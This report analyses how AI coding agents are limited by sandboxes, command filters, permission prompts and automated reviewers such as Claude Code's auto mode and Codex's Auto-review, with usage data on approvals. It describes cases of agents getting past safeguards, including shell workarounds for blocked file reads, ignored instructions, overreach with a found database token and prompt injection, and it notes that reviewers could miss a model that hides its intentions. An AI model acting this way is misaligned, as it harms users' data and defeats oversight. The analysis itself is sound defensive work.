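# Sandboxes and permission prompts for AI agents, and the freedom users give them in practice

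## How an AI agent's access is limited, and the terms used

An AI agent is a program that connects a large language model to tools, so that the model can act on a computer as well as write text. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems, defines agents as systems that combine language models with ordinary software to call and run external tools. A coding agent reads and edits the files of a software project, runs tests and issues commands, often on the developer's own machine. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. A computer-use agent operates graphical programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. One example is ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote machine.

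Agents generally act with the authority of the person who started them. A coding agent runs commands under that person's user account, and a browser agent uses whatever logins are open in its browser. Developers therefore ship agents with limits, most of which users can tighten or loosen, so the damage an agent could do depends on both the default limits and the user's changes.

### The agent loop

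The model only produces text. A second program, the harness, carries out the actions the model requests and applies the limits on them. Each requested action, such as running a shell command, editing a file or clicking in a browser, is a tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as OpenAI built it. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message. The model replies with either a tool call or a final answer to the user. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating these steps until the model gives a final answer. A session runs from when the user launches the agent until the task ends or the user stops it, and can contain hundreds of these cycles.

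Anthropic gives an example session in which the user types only "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" and the agent makes five tool calls. The model first calls for `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests, and gets back three failures. It then reads `auth.ts` and the matching test file, edits the code and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model writes a one-sentence summary.

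All of those calls passed through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to set limits. But one of the tools is a shell, and Anthropic says the agent can use it to run any command that the user could run. Tool results also enter the same prompt as the user's instructions, so text in a file or on a web page reaches the model by much the same route as a request from the user. The loop continues after a refusal. The model receives a rejection message as the result of its call and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

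This report does not count a written instruction, such as "do not read my SSH key" (the file that logs a user in to other machines), as a limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of public reports of file damage by agents, describes cases in which the model acknowledged an instruction and then ignored it. In other cases the instruction was lost because harnesses summarize the older part of a long conversation to save space, and the summary can leave a rule out. A better model might stop ignoring instructions, but it still would not see a rule that the summary had left out.

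### One request through the layers of control

If an agent asked to "fix the failing test" attempts something harmful while working on it, six layers could stop the attempt. The layers are much the same across products, but products differ in which ones they turn on and the order they apply them in.

The built-in tool policy governs the harness's own tools for reading, searching and editing files. The harness implements these tools, so it has the exact path of every file they touch. It can allow an edit to `auth.ts`, ask the user before an edit outside the project, and refuse to open a file of passwords. The policy does not cover shell commands. In several of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the harness blocked the file tool from reading a file, and the agent opened the same file with `cat`, a shell command that prints a file's contents.

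A command filter compares the text of each shell command with a list of patterns. An allow rule lets a class of tool calls run without a prompt, and a deny rule blocks it. For example, a user can add an allow rule for `npm test` to avoid confirming every test run. In Claude Code, a deny rule applies even in bypass mode, which runs tool calls without permission prompts or automated review. The filter is weak because it checks only the text of a command, not its effect. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration names, and the agent may be allowed to edit that configuration. To prevent deletion, a user would have to block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and, as Zhong and colleagues point out, countless alternatives.

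A tool call that no rule settles may go to a permission prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse the call before it runs. Only the user knows what he or she wanted, but the prompt shows a command, which may not reveal everything it will do. Approving `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, authorises any code in the script. Zhong and colleagues give a more harmful example, in which an agent runs `cargo build`, the standard build command for the Rust language, on a project that includes malicious third-party code. The build script reads the user's SSH key and alters the shell configuration, but the user has seen only the build command. Approving a prompt can also grant more than it appears to. In an example from the same study, Codex sought approval for a dense script that replaced one word in one file, and one option was never to be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that rewrites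 files in place. Users' attention can also decline as they answer many permission prompts, which is called approval fatigue.

In automated review, a second model answers permission prompts in place of the user. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. According to Anthropic, allow and deny rules apply first, most reads and edits within the project then run automatically, and a classifier judges most of the remaining tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This prevents the agent from arguing for approval and keeps hostile text in a file from reaching the classifier directly. It also means the classifier lacks some information about where things came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell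 whether the agent looked that name up or made it up. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier allowed an action it should have blocked, it had identified the danger correctly but had wrongly treated an earlier remark by the user as permission.

Broad allow rules can let calls bypass the classifier. For example, a rule that permits every command beginning with `python` would let the agent run any program without the classifier checking it. Claude Code therefore suspends such rules when it enters auto mode, though Anthropic concedes that any list of them will be incomplete.

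A sandbox is an enforced limit, such as a container or an operating-system restriction, on the files and network a process can use. Permission settings decide whether a call runs, while a sandbox restricts what the call can access once it is running. If the script behind `npm test` tries to write to a protected system folder, the operating system blocks the write, however the command is written. The restriction also applies to every program the script starts. Anthropic argues that both file and network isolation are necessary, because without network isolation an agent under an attacker's influence could send out files such as SSH keys, and without file isolation it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

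A sandbox restricts actions regardless of their purpose, so an agent with the write access it needs to fix a test can also delete every file in the project. Network limits are similarly coarse. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox checks the name of the site a program contacts but does not inspect encrypted traffic, so data can leave through an approved site. That sandbox applies to shell commands, while the built-in file tools and MCP servers (add-on programs that connect an agent to outside services) run directly on the user's machine. Bolin describes the same division in Codex, where MCP tools must enforce their own guardrails. Running the entire harness inside a container or a virtual machine (a simulated separate computer) restricts these tools too. Some legitimate commands fail inside a sandbox, and several harnesses then ask the user for permission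 to rerun them outside it.

The last layer lies outside the agent's computer. When the agent contacts a code-hosting site or a database, it presents a credential, such as a password or an access token, and the remote service allows whatever that credential permits. The service normally has no record of the agent's task and cannot distinguish the agent from its user, so the control is blunt. It is also dependable, because rephrasing a command does not get around it. Anthropic uses this control in its cloud sessions by keeping the user's real credential for GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, outside the virtual machine. The machine holds only a short-lived substitute valid for that session. Mistakes at this layer are the hardest to repair. Claude Code saves copies of files before editing them so that users can go back, but Anthropic warns that this does not work for databases,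 deployments or other remote systems.

Some of these layers don't apply to computer-use agents. A mouse click has no command text for a filter to match. When Claude Code controls the screen, it works on the user's actual desktop, with a permission prompt for each application, so the sandbox around its shell commands doesn't protect against what it does there.

### Nominal boundary, effective latitude and reach

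The nominal boundary is the limit that a product's documentation and default settings describe. Effective latitude is everything an agent can do in a given session without a person, an automated reviewer or the operating system stopping it first. Reach is the files, accounts and live systems that an agent's process and credentials give access to. Effective latitude cannot extend beyond reach, and the rules, prompts and reviewers in force determine how much of that reach it covers.

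A hypothetical example shows how the three can differ. A developer wants a failing test fixed overnight, so she starts the agent in a container with bypass mode on. So far she is following Anthropic's advice to use bypass mode only behind an isolation boundary of this kind. A configuration file in the project folder contains a token for the company's live customer database, and the container's network rules allow connections to that database because some tests need a database. The test fails because of a leftover record. The agent finds the token, connects, empties the table and reruns the test, which passes.

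The container and the database both worked as designed. Nothing outside the project folder changed on the developer's computer, and the database token was valid and allowed deletion. The nominal boundary was the container, but the agent's reach included the customer records. Its effective latitude also included them, because the agent could act on them without a permission prompt or a reviewer's approval.

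Small changes to the case can change one term without changing the others. Turning on permission prompts leaves the reach the same but limits the latitude to what the developer would approve, which is no reduction if the developer approves everything. With a read-only token, the agent can still copy the records but cannot delete them. If the token opens a test database of invented customers, most of the danger disappears, even though the harness settings are unchanged. Inspecting only those settings would therefore miss the most important fact, which is what the token gives access to. Anthropic tells users who build their own containers to review which credentials and tokens are reachable inside them, though users may not do so.

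Evidence from ordinary use is needed to determine how far an agent's access in practice differs from its design, and how much opportunity to do harm that difference gives the agent. Documentation can show the intended limits. An accident report can show how much freedom an agent had in one session, but that session may not be typical, because it became public when something went wrong.

### Three ways harm can arise

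Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, instructions planted by an attacker, and a model with goals of its own. Treating the first two together as the agent's error makes the evidence easier to judge.

Error covers both bad execution and bad judgment. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads an unquoted tilde as shorthand for that directory. Bad judgment is often overreach, which means acting beyond the task the user assigned, such as by using a credential the agent found while looking for something else. Errors can happen without an adversary and, other things equal, should grow roughly with use, so accident reports and reviews of ordinary sessions provide direct evidence about them.

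Prompt injection exploits the mixing of data and instructions in the loop. An attacker plants text addressed to the model in a web page or project file, and the model follows it. The programmer and commentator Simon Willison also distinguishes this from accidental damage, and he worries about it more. Past incidents are a poor guide to the risk because their number depends on how many attackers have tried. Effective latitude is more informative because it determines what a successful attacker could do. The malicious build script described earlier also belongs in this group, although in that case the attacker's code does the damage and the model need not be deceived.

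An agent's own aims are the least documented source of harm. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it tests for agents acting on their own aims but did not see this in practice. Research on permissions mostly leaves the possibility aside. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems and found that most of those with a stated threat model guard against an agent that is fallible or under outside influence, not a malicious one. An agent's good conduct is evidence about its aims only if it had a real opportunity to do harm and someone would have noticed if it had done so. Unlike an agent that makes errors, one with its own aims could also wait for a favourable session, so the most freedom it ever gets may matter more than the average.

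The same tool call can have any of these three causes. An agent might send a file of passwords to an outside address because it misunderstood a debugging task, followed an instruction on a web page or pursued a goal of its own, and the command would look identical in the log.

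## What the products' documentation and hands-on comparisons show

Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six coding harnesses on three of these layers: the policy for the harness's own file tools, the command filter and the sandbox.

| Harness | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Command filter as shipped | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
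| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 rules | Opt-in |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, deny writing | 120 rules | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 rules | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Deny | 75 rules | Opt-in |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Deny | 122 rules | Opt-in |

"On, with fallback" means that shell commands run in a sandbox, and if a command fails there, the harness offers to rerun it without the sandbox.

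Codex and Cursor rely mainly on the sandbox and let the agent edit project files without asking. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot leave the sandbox off unless the user turns it on, and ask before each edit. OpenCode has no sandbox and doesn't ask about project edits, so it relies heavily on its ten command rules. The number of rules is a poor guide to strictness because a rule can allow a command as well as block it, so a long list may just mean fewer prompts.

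The rows for OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code Copilot describe those products as they were when Zhong and colleagues wrote their paper for a September 2026 conference. For the other two products, the companies' own documentation provides some corrections.

The Codex row is right on the main point. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in May 2026, Codex runs commands in a sandbox that limits writing to the project folder and temporary folders, with network access off. The table lists edits to files elsewhere as refused, but OpenAI has Codex ask before making them. OpenAI also recommends starting in read-only mode in any folder without version control, the software that records earlier versions of a project. In folders with version control, the sandbox makes those records read-only, so a sandboxed command can change the current files but can't erase the saved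 history.

The Claude Code row still describes the sandbox correctly, but its "ask before writing" refers to a mode that Anthropic now calls Manual, which is no longer the default for most new sessions.

### How Claude Code's default changed during 2026

Claude Code has six permission modes. In manual mode, it asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. "Accept edits" mode drops the prompts for edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the project folder. In plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes changes, and normally can't edit the source until the user approves the plan. "Don't ask" mode refuses every call that would have needed a prompt, which suits unattended jobs with a fixed list of permitted actions. The other two are auto mode and bypass mode.

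Even Manual mode restricts Claude Code less than its description may suggest. Claude Code asks before its file tools touch anything outside the project folder, but Anthropic points out that this boundary is only a prompt. A shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can, unless the user has also turned on the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan. Manual mode was the default at the time. Anthropic presented auto mode as a safer alternative to bypass mode but still recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode reached the individual Pro plan in the spring, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, and became generally available on 10 July.

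In a larger change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic argued that users approve nearly all prompts anyway, and that automated review had matched or beaten manual review in its tests. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, although some would see a one-time offer to switch.

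For about six weeks, enterprise customers and those who use Claude through the API or a cloud provider had to opt in to auto mode, because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change. According to Anthropic's Claude Code changelog (2026), auto mode became the default on 25 September for sessions through outside cloud providers, and on 28 September for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Administrators can still choose another default or disable auto mode. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode.

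In unattended runs, a script starts the agent and nobody is watching. On 29 September Anthropic began starting some of these runs in auto mode too, but it reversed the change in a later release. They now start in Manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise users already have the new default in Claude Code's terminal and VS Code versions. Anthropic gave no date for changing the default in their other apps, but promised to email Enterprise administrators first.

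### How auto mode decides

In the failing test example, auto mode runs the agent's edit to `auth.ts` at once because the file is inside the project folder. It also runs `npm test` at once if the user has an allow rule for it. Otherwise, the classifier reviews the command. If the agent then tries to upload the test log to a public website, the classifier reviews that too, because no rule allows or blocks the upload.

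A few calls still go to the user in auto mode. Anyone can write an "ask" rule that forces a prompt for a certain command. Claude Code also prompts the user the first time one of its file tools tries to read something outside the project. Writes to protected locations go to the classifier, even if an allow rule would otherwise let them through.

According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions other than read-only lookups, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

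At launch, Anthropic split the decision about whether to block an action into two stages to save time and money. First, the model was told to err towards blocking and gave only a quick yes or no. If it flagged the action, it reviewed the same material again and reasoned step by step before deciding. A separate detector scanned web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions before the agent read them. If it found something suspicious, it added a warning, but the agent still received the text.

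By default the classifier trusts the project folder and the remote repositories that the user had configured when the session started. It treats everything else as external. Anthropic's list of blocked actions is long and quite specific. It includes:

- sending sensitive data to outside addresses, or downloading code and running it straight away
- deploying to production, or changing a live database's structure
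- irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session
- merging a code change that no human has approved, or disabling a test that guards security
- launching another agent without a sandbox or human approval, or altering the session's own transcript

Auto mode's list of permitted actions lets the agent install the third-party packages that a project already declares and push code to the repository it is working in. The agent may also read `.env`, a file in which developers often keep credentials, and send each credential to the service it belongs to. This is reasonable for ordinary work, since a program often can't run without its credentials. But auto mode would also let the agent in the earlier database example connect with the token it had found. The classifier would then have to block the agent when it tried to empty the table. At that point the classifier wouldn't have the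 contents of the configuration file, so it might have little besides the command and the user's request to indicate that the database was live.

Auto mode suspends allow rules that permit any shell command, any program in a language such as Python, or any script that a package manager can run, because these rules would let commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force. Claude Code restores the broad rules when the user leaves auto mode. As a result, a user with a broad Python rule who switches to Manual mode for closer control has less control over Python commands, which then run without a classifier check or a prompt.

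When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, usually just the name of the rule, and the agent can look for a safer way to do the job. The user sees a notification and can overrule many blocks, but Anthropic requires approval given in conversation to be specific. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't authorise overwriting a shared code history unless the user also names the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing one. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, but the restriction can be lost when Claude Code summarises a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must remain in force.

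Auto mode blocks some actions even if the user approves them in conversation. Anthropic calls these blocks hard denials, and they mainly cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to manual approval. Users can't change these thresholds. Approving the next prompt turns auto mode back on. In an unattended run, where nobody can answer a prompt, the launch version ended the run at this point, but Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

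### How Codex's Auto-review compares

OpenAI released its own version of auto mode, called Auto-review, about a month later. It is off by default, so approval requests in Codex go to the user unless the user or an administrator turns it on.

The main difference is what triggers a review. Codex's sandbox stays on, and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond it, such as reaching the network or editing files outside the project. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a change of reviewer that grants no new permissions. On the failing-test task, the agent could edit `auth.ts` and run the tests without review, but uploading the log would need network access, so that request would go to the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled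 9,280, and the reviewer considered the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way to proceed in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Each arrangement leaves a different gap. If an agent in Codex decides to delete a project data folder that nobody has backed up, the deletion runs without review unless a command rule catches it, because the folder is inside the sandbox. Claude Code's classifier would review the same shell command, and under its rules, it should block the destruction of files that predate the session. But if the classifier wrongly allows a command and the user hasn't turned on the sandbox, that command can affect anything the user's account can reach. In Codex, a command that runs inside the default sandbox can write only to the project and temporary folders and can't contact the internet. Claude Code users can get both kinds of protection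 by combining its sandbox with auto mode, but they have to set that up themselves.

OpenAI also gives its reviewer more context than Anthropic gives its classifier. The reviewer, itself a Codex agent, receives the relevant tool results and the agent's visible comments, and it can look things up, though it rarely does. It can therefore check where a file name or job number came from, which Anthropic's classifier often can't do. However, text planted by an attacker can reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Anthropic gives its classifier less context to avoid this risk, and also found that the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions when it received the extra material.

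OpenAI sorts requests by risk. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk ones need sufficient authorisation from the user, and critical ones never run. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action doesn't run. After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to try to get the same result another way, and it ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer reviews the action again and may still refuse it.

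Broad allow rules are a problem in Codex too. Its rules can let a command run outside the sandbox without a review, and OpenAI warns that rules covering all of Python "often erase the very boundary" that the reviewer protects. OpenAI's documentation advises users to write narrower rules, whereas Claude Code automatically suspends broad ones.

### What researchers found when they tried the settings

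Michael and Roesner tested five products in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work), ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They set up new accounts, gave the products access to a test Gmail account or a local folder, and asked for simple tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each available permission setting, then withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

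They found that the products pushed users towards one of two extremes. Four of the five relied at least partly on frequent prompts. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users the most, for every action that had a permission setting, and users couldn't approve anything in advance. Where the products didn't prompt users, they tended to use automated review that users could barely inspect or adjust.

ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, so the researchers could not approve or forbid its actions there in advance. It opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so in chat mode. The browser runs on OpenAI's machine, so a mistake is less likely to damage the user's own files, but this does not protect the user's email.

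The most surprising result came from the Claude chatbot, which created an email draft without asking even though the setting for creating drafts was on "Needs approval". The browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A user would expect a prompt from a setting with that name, and the only stricter option was to block the tool completely, though an unsent draft is a minor action and the user may well have wanted it. In Claude Cowork, old sessions still had access to a folder when the user reopened them, and the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the app.

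Codex did better in the comparison because its automated review was a visible setting that users could turn off, though only for all tools at once. The criticism that automated review is opaque also applies less to coding tools in general. OpenAI publishes the default policy that its reviewer follows, and Claude Code users can print the classifier's full list of rules. Users who read these will know what the reviewer is supposed to do, but they still can't be sure how it will treat a particular command.

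The tests covered closed products from only two companies, and these products change quickly. Anthropic extended auto mode in October, after the tests, so some of the settings may now work differently. But the tests show that a setting's label isn't reliable evidence of what an agent can do.

Academic designs don't yet offer a ready replacement. Michael and Roesner checked the 21 proposed systems in their survey for three qualities: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Each quality appeared in eleven or twelve systems, but no system fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which most of the commercial products allow.

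### What each design costs

A sandbox gives the strongest protection while it is on, but it also blocks legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that stopped test suites, software builds and access to graphics processors. Each failure can lead to another request to run something outside the sandbox, and they report that repeated requests push users to turn the sandbox off entirely. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same pressure at OpenAI, where ordinary network calls and simple Python scripts had to wait for approval. If users turn off a strict default, the agent can end up with more freedom than it would have had under a looser default that they kept.

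One remedy is to fit the sandbox to the work. OpenAI requires its own staff to use the sandbox and turns on Auto-review, but it also lets Codex write to developers' usual folders. Its network policy allows expected sites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This setup takes an administrator who knows what developers need, and someone working alone may not have one. Codex's cloud version also limits what can be lost by providing secrets while it prepares the machine and removing them before the agent starts work. This rules out tasks in which the agent itself needs a credential.

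Permission prompts let the person who knows the task's purpose decide, but they interrupt the work. Claude Code now makes them easy to avoid. Many of its shell prompts include an option that both approves the command and switches to auto mode. One option for approving the agent's plan also starts auto mode, or bypass mode if the user launched the session with bypass mode available.

Automated review removes most interruptions but adds a new source of error. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace human review of sensitive operations. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so the user loses some chances to correct a misunderstanding. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that is strategically hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless,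 or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

Documentation is a good guide to these intended trade-offs, but it can't show which limits applied in a particular session, because those depend on the version, the plan, the user's settings and sometimes changes the company makes from its servers. On 9 November, for instance, Anthropic changed how Claude Code treats "mods", add-ons that alter the harness's behaviour. Mods that Claude writes now turn on without the user's approval in auto and bypass modes, and a mod's own tool calls don't trigger prompts even where the user has an ask rule, though deny rules still apply.

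Codex's sandbox sometimes fails inside a container, and OpenAI then advises developers to let the container provide the isolation and run Codex in its full-access mode. An agent in that mode may therefore be running in a well-built container or have free access to someone's laptop, so the name of the setting may not show how much freedom the agent has. OpenAI also warns that a malicious project could still send out anything stored in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

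## What usage records and settings files show

Companies that run coding agents can count how often users approve prompts and which permission mode they start in. Outsiders can't see those records, but they can read the settings files that some developers leave in public code repositories. Most of the evidence of both kinds concerns Claude Code, and nearly all of it describes behaviour when Manual mode was the default, before auto mode replaced it in August 2026.

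### Approvals, bypass mode and allow rules

Anthropic released its fullest set of figures when it announced that change. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Of all users, 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand.

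In March, Anthropic had put the approval rate at 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. But neither post states which period or which users its figure covers. Users may have become less attentive, the models may have begun to propose fewer objectionable commands, or the company may have counted differently.

The 25% bypass figure measures how often users turned prompts off, which differs somewhat from how often agents could act without restriction. It includes any sessions that ran inside a container, as Anthropic advises. It leaves out unattended runs and sessions in which the user switched to bypass mode later.

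The 62% is harder to use because it combines users who clicked "don't ask again" for one routine command, such as `npm test`, with users who turned on bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts. It also seems to count anyone who had ever done either, so a single click months earlier would be enough.

The allow rules are more worrying. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node.js that runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic regards the two as essentially equivalent in practice. If these are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who had written an allow rule had written one broad enough to run arbitrary code, and only about 1.5% of users had nothing but narrow rules. The wording could also mean percentages of the people who had written rules, in which case about 24% of users had such a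 broad rule. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. All of them support the case that manual approval wasn't working, and they come from private records that nobody outside the company can check. But they also reflect badly on a default that Anthropic had chosen and kept for most of the product's life, which gave it some reason not to exaggerate them.

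### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users click through by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence for this. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, barely less than the 100% of someone who approves everything without reading it.

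Users who approve 97% of prompts refuse far more than a perfect reviewer would, but their refusals may have little to do with danger. They might refuse a harmless command because it tests the wrong file or because they have changed the plan. The table shows how four reviewers would score on the same 1,000 prompts.

| Reviewer | Harmless prompts refused, out of 999 | Response to the dangerous prompt | Approval rate |
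|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | Refuses | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | Approves | 100% |
| Particular and careful | 29 | Refuses | 97% |
| Particular but careless | 30 | Approves | 97% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, yet one stops the dangerous command and the other lets it run. The general relationship is simple. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *f* the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses, and *m* the share of dangerous prompts that the user approves. Then

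approval rate = (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *dm*.

When *d* is 0.001, raising *m* from 0 to 1 changes the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The approval rate therefore depends almost entirely on *f*, while the harm depends on *d* and *m*. Measuring *m* requires showing people commands known to be dangerous, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers.

Automated reviewers don't get bored as people do, but they also refuse very little. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox in a sample of the company's internal use. Cursor says that a similar reviewer in its coding tool blocks around 4% of the actions it considers. Anthropic's launch version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff. But when Anthropic tested that version on 52 real cases of overreach, the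 reviewer let 17% of them through. Its low rate of blocking ordinary work did not indicate how many dangerous actions it would miss.

These reviewers see a different mix of requests than Claude Code users do, so their rates can't serve as a target. But given those rates, it is hard to argue that approving 97% of prompts is by itself a sign of carelessness.

Users' attention is still likely to suffer. Anthropic says developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to prompts, and people now spend an average of 20 hours a week in Claude Code, according to its study of some 400,000 sessions. If a user saw 100 prompts a day and one in a thousand was for a dangerous command, they would meet a dangerous command about once every ten working days. In between, they could approve every prompt without reading it and be right each time, except for commands they objected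 to for other reasons.

### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject plans thirteen times as often as they refuse individual permission requests. This contrast is better evidence than the approval rate because it shows that users don't simply agree to whatever Claude Code puts in front of them. They often object when they can evaluate a proposal and can still change course easily. This makes it more plausible that the format or number of command prompts discourages scrutiny.

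But plans and commands also differ in how often they deserve rejection. A plan proposes how to do the whole task, and a user can dislike it for reasons unrelated to safety. It may solve the wrong problem, for example, or add a library the team doesn't use. Rejecting a plan can be an ordinary part of improving it, and Anthropic doesn't say whether a request for revision counts as a rejection. A command is often one step in work the user has already agreed to. If 39% of plans need changes and only 3% of commands do, a perfectly attentive user would produce the same figures.

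People who ask for a plan have chosen to review the agent's approach in advance, so they may also be more careful than the average user, or have harder tasks. A better test would compare how often the same users refuse risky and routine commands. If they refused a command that deletes a database no more often than one that lists a folder, the prompts would be hard to defend as a safeguard. Anthropic's announcement gives only the overall rate.

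### Auto-approval and interruptions

Some users who stop answering prompts may still be watching the agent. The main evidence comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026), which included interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

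Interruptions also increased with experience. Anthropic measured them per turn, the period from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

One interpretation is that users become less vigilant and turn prompts off because they are tired of them. With less guidance, the agent would then go wrong more often, and users would have to stop it more often. Anthropic prefers another interpretation, in which experienced users no longer approve every step but still monitor the work and intervene when it needs redirecting.

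Experienced users interrupted the agent nearly twice as often as beginners, which suggests that they hadn't stopped watching it entirely. But the increase doesn't show that they were supervising more overall. A user who turns prompts off can no longer redirect the agent by refusing a command and has to interrupt it instead, so interruptions could rise even if the total number of corrections fell. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

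It isn't clear how much of the change comes from experience. Someone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by 18 February, when the study appeared, must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Claude Code's default at the time also required approval, so some of the increase may just be new users finding the setting they preferred.

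Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 user interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Less often, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Preventing a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have prevented one. This suggests that experienced users were mostly supervising the quality and speed of the work.

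Supervising by exception also risks interrupting too late. A permission prompt holds the command until the user answers, but an interruption comes while the agent is already acting, and deleting a folder can take less than a second. A late interruption may be good enough if the project has backups, but it won't bring back a sent email or undo a change to a live database.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, so users could usually check the result soon afterwards. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, though it fell somewhat after mid-January. Probably few users watched the screen throughout turns this long.

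Running several agents at once divides the user's attention further. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage data, found that more than 10% of Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. These users may well be checking the finished work, but they can't closely follow every command.

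Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. Mistakes are probably harder to notice in the complex work, where people were less involved.

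The agent can also pause on its own. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and 11% of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These pauses can happen even in bypass mode, but they depend on the model recognising its own uncertainty. They may also be less frequent now than during the study, because auto mode encourages the agent to keep going without asking.

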